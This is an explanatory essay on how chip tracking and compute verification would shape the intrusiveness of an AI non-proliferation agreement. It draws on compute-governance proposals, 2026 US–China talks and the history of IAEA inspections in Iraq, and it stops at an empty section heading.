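# How Chip Tracking and Compute Verification Affect the Intrusiveness of AI Arms Control

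## What an AI non-proliferation agreement would have to enforce

An AI non-proliferation agreement would be a pact among states to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to new holders, roughly as nuclear treaties try to do with nuclear weapons. No states have signed one. Most proposals start from the fact that building the most capable AI systems takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, but they differ on how closely inspectors should watch those chips and the people who use them. Some advocates think that governments that begin tracking chips early could later enforce a pact without entering homes or reading private messages. Critics answer that early tracking would only postpone such intrusion, or that the tracking system would itself become a tool of surveillance.

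### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Computing power, or "compute", is one of three technical ingredients of an AI system. The others are data, which the system learns from, and algorithms, the procedures by which it learns. During training, chips process the data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) estimate that the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

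A rough calculation shows why this takes so many chips. Consider a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size above which a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their runs. One Nvidia H100, a chip designed for AI work, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A single H100 would need nearly 8,000 years to finish the run, while 30,000 would need a little over three months. Those chips would also have to be close together, usually in one data centre, because they constantly exchange partial results over very fast links. They would draw about 21 megawatts, excluding cooling.

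*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware, which is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a very concentrated supply chain. Compute is detectable because a cluster of 30,000 chips needs a large building, a heavy grid connection and a conspicuous purchase order. It is excludable because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold and an official can confiscate. It is quantifiable because an inspector who knows the number and type of chips at a site can work out the most that the site could compute in a month. A handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the machines that fabrication requires. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of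 the most advanced AI chips.

Data and algorithms have none of these properties. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it onto a portable drive and leave the original in place. An algorithm may be only an idea, which a researcher can carry out of the building in her head.

Concentration looks the least durable of the four. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was placing few orders in November 2026 for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind". If they catch up, a registry that relies on the sales records of Western suppliers and TSMC will miss a growing share of the world's chips, and tracking will depend on Beijing's cooperation.

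A more basic limit is that all four properties apply only to compute in large quantities. Heim and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can and took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. By the same calculation as before, about thirty H100s could do that training in three months. That many chips fit in four ordinary AI servers, which would use too little electricity for a power company to notice. Sastry and colleagues therefore advise governments to leave small-scale compute out of the rules. This is good advice for civil liberties, but it works only as long as dangerous systems also need large amounts of compute.

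### Training, use and research

An agreement might restrict the training of new models, the use of existing ones, or research into better methods. Which of these it restricts strongly affects how intrusive inspections must be.

Training is the easiest to police. A cap on the size of training runs turns on how many chips worked together and for how long, and an inspector can learn that without reading anybody's files. Heim and colleagues note that data-centre operators already know how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. The traffic is informative, since a cluster that serves the public needs a constant flow of it, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. (This clue is probably weaker now than in 2024. Developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and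 learns from its scores, and much of that work consists of simply running the model.)

Some rules on use limit where a model runs or how much it is used. For example, a government might allow a certain model to run only at registered data centres, which inspectors could check much as they would check a training cap. Other rules limit the purpose of use, such as a ban on helping anyone design a pathogen. Chips do the same kind of arithmetic for banned and permitted purposes, so enforcing these rules requires a person or an automated filter to examine what users type, which means monitoring private communications.

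Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of ability, so a training cap that was low enough one year will be too high a few years later. Officials can then lower the cap, which brings smaller clusters and many more owners under the rules, or they can try to slow research on algorithms. Enforcing a training cap mostly involves monitoring machines. But much research consists of small experiments, papers and conversation, which leave hardly any trace in compute. To police it, inspectors would have to monitor what people publish, whom they work for and perhaps what they say to each other.

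### Four tasks of enforcement

Enforcing any AI non-proliferation agreement would require finding the chips, checking what they are used for, searching for hidden ones, and punishing violations.

The basic tool for finding AI chips is a registry of who holds each chip and where, which owners update at every sale or move. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry, among other measures. Manufacturers' sales records can provide the initial entries. Owners and inspectors can then confirm the entries through location verification, which ranges from checking serial numbers in person to timing signals from the chips.

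Checks on how chips are used take place at declared sites, the data centres that a party has registered under the agreement and opened to inspectors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four methods: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, measuring devices in the hardware, and legal protection for whistleblowers. It also describes a lighter arrangement in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company would confirm the notice before providing the chips. This depends heavily on the cloud company taking part, and the Board concedes that a developer could rent capacity in another jurisdiction instead.

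An agreement would also have to cover undeclared compute, meaning chips that inspectors do not know about or cannot locate. Smugglers have taken AI chips past American export controls, and Iraq once ran a secret nuclear programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. A search might begin with electricity records, satellite pictures, customs files and informants, and end with officers searching a building. These searches would probably do most of the harm to civil liberties, because searchers who do not know where the chips are will inevitably trouble people who have none. Even a registry that covered 99% of a stock of ten million chips would miss 100,000, enough for three of the clusters in the calculation above.

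Chips are excludable, so punishment can be unusually physical. A government can cut off a violator's supply or confiscate the chips it already has. Some proposals would build penalties or prevention into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues consider chips that can connect only to a limited number of others, and chips that a regulator could restrict remotely. Heim and colleagues describe a shared "start switch" that would let a risky training run begin only after several parties had given cryptographic approval, and they compare it to the locks that stop one person from firing a nuclear weapon. Such devices might make raids unnecessary, but they would also give a great deal of power to whoever holds the keys. If the violator is a state, the options extend to sanctions, sabotage and military force.

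### Four questions about intrusiveness

People in this debate who call each other's proposals "intrusive" often mean different things. It helps to break intrusiveness into four questions.

The same verification procedure can be trivial or sweeping depending on whom officials choose to monitor. The narrowest version would cover only a few chip makers and the operators of large data centres. Broader versions would add the customers who rent from those operators, then small firms and universities, and finally anyone with a capable computer at home. "Know your customer" checks, for example, require a seller to establish who is buying. Heim and colleagues argue that consumers would lose almost no privacy if these checks applied only to direct purchasers of very large amounts of cloud compute.

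Verification measures differ in how much they reveal. The least intrusive show only which building a chip is in. More intrusive measures show how many chips ran, for how long, and with how much power and traffic. The most intrusive show content, including the code, the data, the model's weights and the messages that users send and receive. Even the less intrusive measures can reveal more than intended. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns of a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even basic facts about location or capacity could give away other strategic information. A published count of chips in a data centre is little threat to a private citizen, but a defence ministry may have a lot to fear from it and may refuse to sign an agreement for that reason.

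Enforcers' powers might be limited to making requests, or they might extend to imposing fines, entering sites with or without a warrant, seizing equipment, disabling it remotely or, between states, bombing it.

*How easily could someone abuse the powers?* This depends partly on design and partly on who is in charge. Sastry and colleagues, who support governing compute, list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and the concentration of power among its main dangers. The safeguards that Heim and colleagues propose are mostly standard in administrative law: limits on what information a regulator may demand and from whom, judicial review, internal inspectors general, protection for whistleblowers, and public reports. These safeguards are worth having, but they depend on strong courts and legislatures, and an international pact would also operate in countries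 where those are weak. A system that never collects content is harder to abuse than one that collects it and relies on rules against viewing it.

A verification regime can collect a lot of information about a few people or a little about many. Resident inspectors who read the training code at twenty data centres would learn a great deal about very few people, while a compulsory register of every gaming computer would record almost nothing about each of hundreds of millions of owners. It is not obvious which is more intrusive, and giving each regime a single score for intrusiveness requires deciding how to weigh a company's secrets against a household's privacy.

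### Weak and strong monitoring

Monitoring is weak when inspectors rely mainly on what companies tell them. A firm signs a statement saying how many chips it owns and that it has trained no model above the limit, and auditors periodically check the statement against the firm's records. Under strong monitoring, inspectors have a full registry of chips and continuously check how the owners use them.

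Much of the difference comes from timing. The hypothetical run of 10²⁶ FLOP took about three months. An auditor who visits once a year could arrive after the run has finished, the model has been copied elsewhere and the chips have returned to ordinary work. Falsified records might hide the run permanently. Inspectors need to detect cheating within the breakout time, which is the period a party needs to reach the forbidden capability once it starts to cheat. Continuous checks could detect it in the first days if it takes place on chips in the registry.

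The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting does not replace external verification. But it expects that sophisticated checks built into chips would take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's compute, so an agreement would have to begin with self-reporting, cryptographic records or both. Any agreement signed soon would therefore be weak at first, and would get stronger only if someone paid to develop and install the chip-based checks.

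Strong monitoring usually reveals more to inspectors at declared sites than weak monitoring does, but it may be less intrusive for everyone else. Inspectors who can account for nearly every chip have less reason to search for others. Inspectors who know little must either accept the uncertainty or search more widely, and after a scare they are unlikely to accept it.

### The state of US–China talks in December 2026

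As of 5 December 2026, no international agreement obliges any state to limit AI training, declare its chips or admit inspectors, though the two countries that matter most are discussing the issue.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. President Xi's visit to Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two sides to contact each other about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua, the Chinese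 state news agency, reported the same two items in *Urgent* (2026) but called the subject simply AI. In early November, Bessent added that the two sides would share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how that would work. The promise would be very hard to verify because it concerns who gives an order, which cannot be determined by counting chips.

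Washington is acting alone on chips. AsiaOne reported that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

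## Why tracking chips early could reduce later searches

People who want governments to start tracking chips now, before any agreement exists, think an early start would leave inspectors with far fewer hidden chips to search for. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Inspectors must search for any large stock of chips that they cannot account for, because its owners could use it to break the agreement.
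2. Chips sold before tracking begins are unaccounted for.
3. If that stock is large, inspectors will need wide searches, informants and intercepted messages. If it is small, they can do nearly all their work at chip factories and data centres.
4. The world's stock of AI chips is growing fast, so every year of delay adds to the number sold before tracking begins.
5. Governments that start early will therefore have less need for intrusive searches later.

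The need to search is relatively uncontroversial. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject voluntary registration because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips, and developers may soon be able to train one model across several distant buildings.

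Limiting where chips may be kept would make searches simpler. Under the scheme in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), owners could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage and disposal sites, or briefly in transit between them. An inspector who found a rack of chips anywhere else would not have to work out what they had been computing, because their location would already break the rule.

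Chips sold before tracking begins can be partly traced through sellers' records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes building a directory of chip owners from factory output and sales records, leaving out the few chips that individuals buy. Scher and colleagues would demand several years of past records from chip makers and server vendors. But a sales record identifies the first buyer, who may have since resold the chip. New chips are easier to follow because each can be given a unique physical identifier at the factory, as Sastry and colleagues suggest. To track an old chip remotely, officials would have to rely on a software update that its owner could decline to install.

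### How small clusters lead to intrusive methods

A plan by Scher and colleagues for finding the world's existing chips provides the best support for the link between unaccounted chips and intrusive searches. They rate how useful each method would be for clusters of different sizes, and the table lists those they consider very useful to a government searching its own territory.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Target date for registration | Very useful methods |
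|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Day 1 | Compulsory reports, sales records, satellite images, inspections, interviews |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Compulsory reports, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Day 100 | Compulsory reports, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | Year 2 | Compulsory reports, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

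Satellites and sales records would reveal large clusters. One with 10,000 chips, for example, has its own substation. A cluster of 16 chips fits in a cupboard, so police would look for small clusters by posing as chip dealers and infiltrating smuggling networks. Nobody has tried any of this, so the ratings are informed guesses, but it makes sense that larger clusters would be easier to find.

Scher and colleagues expect most of the world's chips to be registered within days, because most are in a few very large facilities. Most clusters would take far longer to register. The threat to civil liberties therefore comes mainly from a small share of the chips, spread over many owners. Early tracking would help most with these chips, since the police would not need to search for a chip that was registered when a university bought it.

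Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* likens chip registration to the American rules for Xanax, an anxiety drug. Factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and fill in forms, and most other people never notice. The ban on cocaine, by contrast, led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. The comparison is helpful, but tracking is not the only difference between the two drugs, since patients can get Xanax legally while cocaine users have to buy from criminals. An agreement that banned a use of chips that many people badly wanted could create a black market even if the registry was good.

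Better tracking might also fail to satisfy domestic opponents of an agreement. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that measures to protect each side's secrets leave some uncertainty, which these opponents can use to demand more assurance. Inspectors who had found 99% of the chips would still face that pressure, but they could resist it much more easily than inspectors who had found half.

### A worked illustration

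Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and that, starting today, every new chip goes into the registry. After three years the stock is eight times as large, so the old, untracked chips make up 12.5% of it.

No registry would catch every new chip. Plan A, a proposed US–China agreement, has a target of tracking 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If the other 1.5% of new chips leak, they add 1.5% of the remaining 87.5%, or about 1.3 percentage points, which raises the untracked share from 12.5% to about 13.8%. At this leak rate, the untracked share after *t* years is 2⁻ᵗ + 0.015 × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ).

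Now suppose an agreement freezes chip production on the day tracking starts. No new, tracked chips are added, so the entire stock starts out untracked, and inspectors have to find and register the old chips. If tracking had begun three years earlier, 13.8% of the stock would have been untracked at the start of the freeze.

Tracking chips early matters most if a freeze on chip production might come suddenly, for example after an AI disaster. While factories keep producing, a late start gradually matters less because untracked chips become a smaller share of the total. After a freeze, the government could make up for a late start only by searching for untracked chips, and it would be doing so when the public was frightened and judges were inclined to defer to it.

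Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. The next table therefore applies the same assumptions to an initial stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, close to the real figure for the end of 2025.

| Policy | Total stock after three years | Untracked chips | Untracked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start tracking now, keep producing | 160 million | 22.1 million | 13.8% |
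| Start tracking in three years, keep producing | 160 million | 160 million | 100% |
| Start tracking now, freeze production now | 20 million | 20 million, before any searches | 100% |

In this illustration, early tracking keeps the number of untracked chips from rising to 160 million. The number still rises slightly, from 20 million to 22.1 million, because of leaks. An immediate freeze leaves slightly fewer untracked chips than three years of tracked growth, although they make up a far larger share of all chips.

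Whether the share or the number matters more depends on the agreement's target. A frontier target follows the most advanced systems. Under it, a hidden project is dangerous if it can keep up with the legal ones, so the share is a reasonable guide. A fixed-capability target forbids a set level of AI ability. The number matters more here, because how many chips a cheat needs to reach that level doesn't depend on how many everyone else owns. Advocates of early tracking should base their argument on the gap between 22 million and 160 million, which is relevant to both targets.

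### How many chips there are and who owns them

The real stock has been growing faster than in the illustration. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports, found that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). In 2025 it tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A *New York Times* article from July 2026, quoted in the newsletter post *Weekly*, forecasts slower growth, with the stock doubling roughly every nine months.

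If the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the chips that exist when tracking starts would be only 2.8% of the stock three years later. If 1.5% of new chips also escaped tracking, the untracked share would be 4.2%, or 7.7% if the stock doubled every nine months instead. Faster growth lowers the untracked share but raises the number of untracked chips, because more new chips leak. Starting from 20 million H100-equivalents, growth of 3.3-fold a year would leave about 30 million untracked after three years, a third of them from leaks.

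These figures measure computing power rather than the number of chips. Epoch AI converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak rate of 8-bit operations with an H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Part of the growth comes from faster chips, so old chips make up a larger share of the chips inspectors would have to find than of the world's computing power.

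Ownership of AI computing power is very concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings alone at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad.

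This makes a late start less alarming than the illustration suggests. Five American companies could tell a regulator where some 14 million H100-equivalents are, probably within weeks and without any searches. About 6 million would remain. Besides the Chinese companies, Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the likely owners as smaller cloud companies (CoreWeave is the largest, and there are at least dozens more), national AI projects backed by non-US governments, firms that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Most of them have business addresses and could register too. Searches would probably be needed eventually for only a small but unknown share of the 6 million.

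The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers that add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around 30% of the world's AI compute. Inspectors who watched only those developers would miss most of it. A registry of chip owners would cover much more, but it would not show who was renting the chips or for what.

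Epoch AI's figures also suggest that, without a registry, outsiders can learn a lot about chip totals but not enough to catch a cheat. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the ownership data do not show which country a chip is in. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction in April that removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, because some of Oracle's chips had been counted in two categories. An error of that size is harmless in research on industry trends, but a million H100s would be enough for more than thirty training clusters of 30,000 chips each.

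Chips also wear out, which should help inspectors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its total. It says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact lifetime is disputed, and that retirements probably make little difference to the total while sales are growing so fast. Retirements would matter more after a freeze. If a tenth of the untracked chips failed each year, 20 million would fall to about 14.6 million in three years. If tracked chips failed at the same rate, the untracked share would stay the same, but a cheat would have fewer untracked chips to use.

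I would not count on this too much, because a company that replaces its chips may sell the old ones rather than scrap them, and a registry can miss second-hand sales. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use at a hidden site.

### Breakout time and the level of permitted AI

How closely inspectors must watch depends on how quickly a country could cheat successfully. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb, would be about a year. Negotiators wanted other governments to have time to notice and respond. An AI agreement could also set a target for breakout time.

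In a simple model, breakout time is the computing still to be done divided by the speed of the chips available to the cheat. If a dangerous system took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the 30,000 H100s in the earlier calculation would need about 96 days to train it from scratch. But a cheat could instead continue training a permitted model, so breakout time also depends on how advanced permitted models are.

| H100s available to the cheat | Permitted model includes 80% of the required training | Permitted model includes 20% of it |
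|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 19 days | 77 days |
| 3,000 | 193 days | 772 days |

Inspectors who visit a data centre once a month would probably catch a 77-day run in progress but could miss a 19-day run, so they would want permanent staff or continuous monitoring to catch the shorter one. At hidden sites, a longer breakout time lets officials wait for a whistleblower or an odd electricity bill and then apply for a warrant, instead of intercepting messages in advance. Early tracking lengthens breakout time by reducing the number of chips available to a cheat, and a low limit on permitted AI lengthens it further by increasing the computation those chips would have to do.

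A low limit is probably more valuable than the table suggests, because the model behind the table leaves out research. Advanced AI already helps engineers design its successors, so a cheater who was allowed a more capable AI would also have better help building the next one. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained an AI that is dangerous to run, an agreement must control the use of AI as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures.

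A low limit makes inspections gentler at each site, but it also brings more owners under the rules and can increase the number of sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the run in the example, and requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a small company or a university department could afford.

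Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement might still leave too little time, because countries would keep their chips. They estimate that if the parties dismantled both the chips and the factories, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option to preserve the safe uses of existing AI.

### What an early start would involve

Governments could begin much of this work without a treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that near-term research and policy can make later agreements cheaper to verify and less threatening to national security. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government fund verification research and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. An early start matters because the most advanced on-chip equipment may need up to four years to develop and another four to spread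 widely, according to estimates cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

Astral Codex Ten favours taking low-risk, reversible steps now and saving strong measures for when the danger is clearer. A rule that chip sellers must report large sales fits this approach fairly well, because a legislature can repeal it. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI compute unilaterally, which fits less well because agencies rarely give up such abilities. Sastry and colleagues take the idea of a registry seriously, but say that governments should work out which privacy interests it would affect before they commit to one.

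The argument for early tracking is sound as far as it goes, but its conclusion depends on facts about technology and governments that arithmetic cannot settle. Critics raise three main objections, which real monitoring regimes and detailed proposals can help to test:

- Will tracking large stocks of chips still prevent intrusive searches if the hardware needed for dangerous AI keeps shrinking?
- Will governments turn the registry and monitoring equipment to other uses, such as watching their own citizens?
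- Will determined cheats evade the monitoring anyway, so that the public gets both the tracking system and the searches?

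## Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq's hidden programme

The case for early tracking depends on the assumption that weak monitoring leads to harsher enforcement later. Iraq's nuclear programme is the best historical test of that assumption. During the 1980s Iraq worked secretly towards a bomb while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully, inspected the sites Iraq had declared. From 1991 Iraq faced some of the most intrusive inspections in history. But it had also just lost a war, so the sequence alone does not prove that weak monitoring led to those inspections.

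### How inspectors checked declared material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. Negotiators concentrated on material because they thought getting enough of it was the main obstacle to building a bomb. Each state reported what material it had and where, and inspectors compared the reports with what they found.

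This worked well for the material that states reported. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, find no significant diversion of nuclear material under these agreements. The trouble was that inspectors could show that a declaration was correct without showing that it was complete. They had several blind spots:

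- They normally saw only "strategic points", places inside declared buildings where the state had agreed to let them take measurements.
- A state could build almost an entire plant in secret, because it did not have to describe the plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.
- Exporters did not have to report sales of specialised nuclear equipment.
- Uranium that was not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment escaped routine inspection.

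Rosenthal and colleagues attribute many of these gaps to compromises between governments that disagreed about how intrusive safeguards should be. The IAEA could request a "special inspection" at undeclared places, but its officials came to see this as a confrontational step that needed compelling evidence. They had little chance of collecting such evidence without access to those places.

### What Iraq hid

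Iraq had declared two reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Tuwaitha research centre. Inspectors had no routine right to enter other buildings on the site, where Iraqi scientists separated plutonium and tested electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. Iraq also had larger undeclared plants around the country, some still under construction. It produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate without having to tell the IAEA where, and bought centrifuge parts from abroad.

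Before the 1991 Gulf War, at least one foreign government suspected that Iraq had an enrichment plant at Tarmiya, and several were intercepting Iraq's centrifuge purchases. None gave the IAEA evidence that pointed to a location. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up a tip about Tarmiya anyway.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a "crash program" to make a weapon from declared highly enriched uranium that was under safeguards, according to exportcontrols.info. Inspectors could have discovered through accounting that the uranium was missing, but they had no means of stopping Iraq from taking it.

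### Inspections after the Gulf War

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had 15 days to declare all its nuclear-weapon materials, equipment and research sites. It had to surrender the materials and accept the destruction of the rest. The IAEA would inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others chosen by the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), a new body also responsible for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. Other countries could not resume buying Iraqi goods until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

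Iraq falsely declared on 19 April that it had no prohibited nuclear material, and eight days later admitted only what the IAEA already knew about, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. In June, Iraqi officials kept an inspection team out of several sites. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), then head of the IAEA's Iraq office, credits surprise visits and swipe samples with forcing Iraq to admit part of the programme by the summer. Iraq had meanwhile secretly destroyed equipment and documents, and inspectors later had to dig in the desert to establish what it had buried.

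The Security Council had allowed 45 days for dismantling the nuclear programme once it approved a plan, but the work took until early 1994. That August the IAEA set up a permanent office in Baghdad, from which its inspectors could visit any place at any time.

These inspections mainly affected officials, scientists and state factories, but they occasionally extended to other places. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, quotes the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, on small demonstrations at a hospital site and at a private home where inspectors found nuclear documents. Most Iraqis had little contact with the inspections, but the sanctions impoverished millions of people who had no part in the nuclear programme. An account of intrusiveness that considered only searches would miss most of the harm that enforcement did in Iraq.

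### The Additional Protocol

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. It gives inspectors several new powers designed to help them find undeclared activities.

States must now declare their whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and their plans for it. They must also report the manufacture of listed equipment, such as centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised nuclear goods.

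In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories analyse single particles from the cloths. Uranium dust on a wall can reveal nearby enrichment, even if the machines have been removed.

Under an Additional Protocol, inspectors can enter every building on a declared nuclear site, which would have covered the hidden laboratories at Tuwaitha. Elsewhere, they can ask to see any location to resolve a question or inconsistency. They must normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for certain visits at declared facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

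Under managed access, the host state can restrict inspectors' access to protect commercial secrets or sensitive nuclear know-how, for example by covering a machine irrelevant to the inspection. It must still let inspectors do enough to establish that there is no undeclared nuclear material. Under the U.S. Code, inspectors in the United States may not see prices, personnel files, patents or research data unless the protocol requires it.

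Governments rejected some of what the IAEA wanted. The agency had proposed that states report both imports and exports of equipment, and that inspectors verify the reports. The final text of the Additional Protocol requires routine reports only of exports, with no systematic verification, and its lists leave out goods that also have non-nuclear uses. By March 2009, 90 NPT members had adopted a protocol, but others, including Iran, Egypt and Brazil, had not.

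| | Safeguards before 1991 | Iraq under Resolution 687 | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was watched | Operators of declared nuclear sites | Officials, scientists, factories and military sites, and occasionally a household | Nuclear operators, researchers, equipment makers and exporters |
| What inspectors saw | Amounts and movements of nuclear material | Almost anything related to banned weapons, including documents and staff | The whole fuel cycle, plus traces of past work |
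| Where they could go | Agreed points in declared buildings | Any place at any time | All of a declared site, and other places on request |
| Enforcement | Referral to the Security Council | Destruction of equipment, sanctions and the threat of force | Referral to the Security Council |

The protocol required much more of the nuclear industry than the old safeguards had. It required almost nothing more of the public, because few people outside the industry own anything a nuclear inspector would want to see.

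### Weak monitoring, defeat or bad conduct?

Iraq's defeat in war seems to explain its harsh inspections better than the weakness of earlier ones does. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described the terms as "some of the strictest measures of surrender in military history". The Security Council granted inspectors their new powers in April 1991, before they had uncovered the hidden programme. Resolution 687 mentions only reports that Iraq had tried to acquire materials for a nuclear weapons programme. It also opened Iraq's chemical, biological and missile sites to inspection, which the IAEA had never monitored.

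Weak monitoring still mattered because it gave Iraq time to build a large programme that inspectors then had to uncover. Iraq's lies made the inspections longer and more aggressive. But the hidden programme and Iraq's bad conduct would not have opened the country to inspectors if Iraq had not been defeated in war, as North Korea soon showed.

In its first nuclear declaration, in 1992, North Korea admitted to separating less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one batch. Samples indicated several batches, and American satellite photographs showed two structures that looked like disguised waste stores. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT. The Security Council failed to change North Korea's mind. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

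South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. It did not disclose them until 1993, partly in response to inspectors' questions. It then let inspectors visit any relevant place and interview former staff, which gave them nearly as much access as they had in Iraq, without any threat of force.

These are only three countries, but they suggest that coercive inspections depend more on who has power over the inspected state than on how well anyone monitored it before. Weak early monitoring of AI in the United States or China would therefore probably not lead to Iraqi-style inspections, since nobody could impose them on either country, and it might lead to no inspections at all. A government can impose searches within its own territory, however, because it already has power over the people it suspects.

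The discovery that Iraq had fooled inspectors did lead governments to accept, through the Additional Protocol, wider monitoring of countries that had done nothing wrong. But Rosenthal and colleagues also list other causes, including American leadership, worries about North Korea and Iraq's inability to influence the talks after its defeat.

Even with stronger safeguards in the 1980s, the later searches might still have been necessary. Baute argues that inspectors with the protocol's powers would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. This is plausible, but Iraq could have moved that work to other sites, as it did with its larger plants.

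The years from 1998 to 2002 are better evidence for advocates of strong monitoring. Inspectors left Iraq just before American and British air strikes in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. Baute recalls that in their absence people took the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence at face value, and that neither satellite pictures nor defectors' stories could settle the matter. The loss of monitoring probably did make force easier to justify. However, on 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that the returning inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and the United States and its allies still invaded within two weeks.

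### When inspections help an attacker

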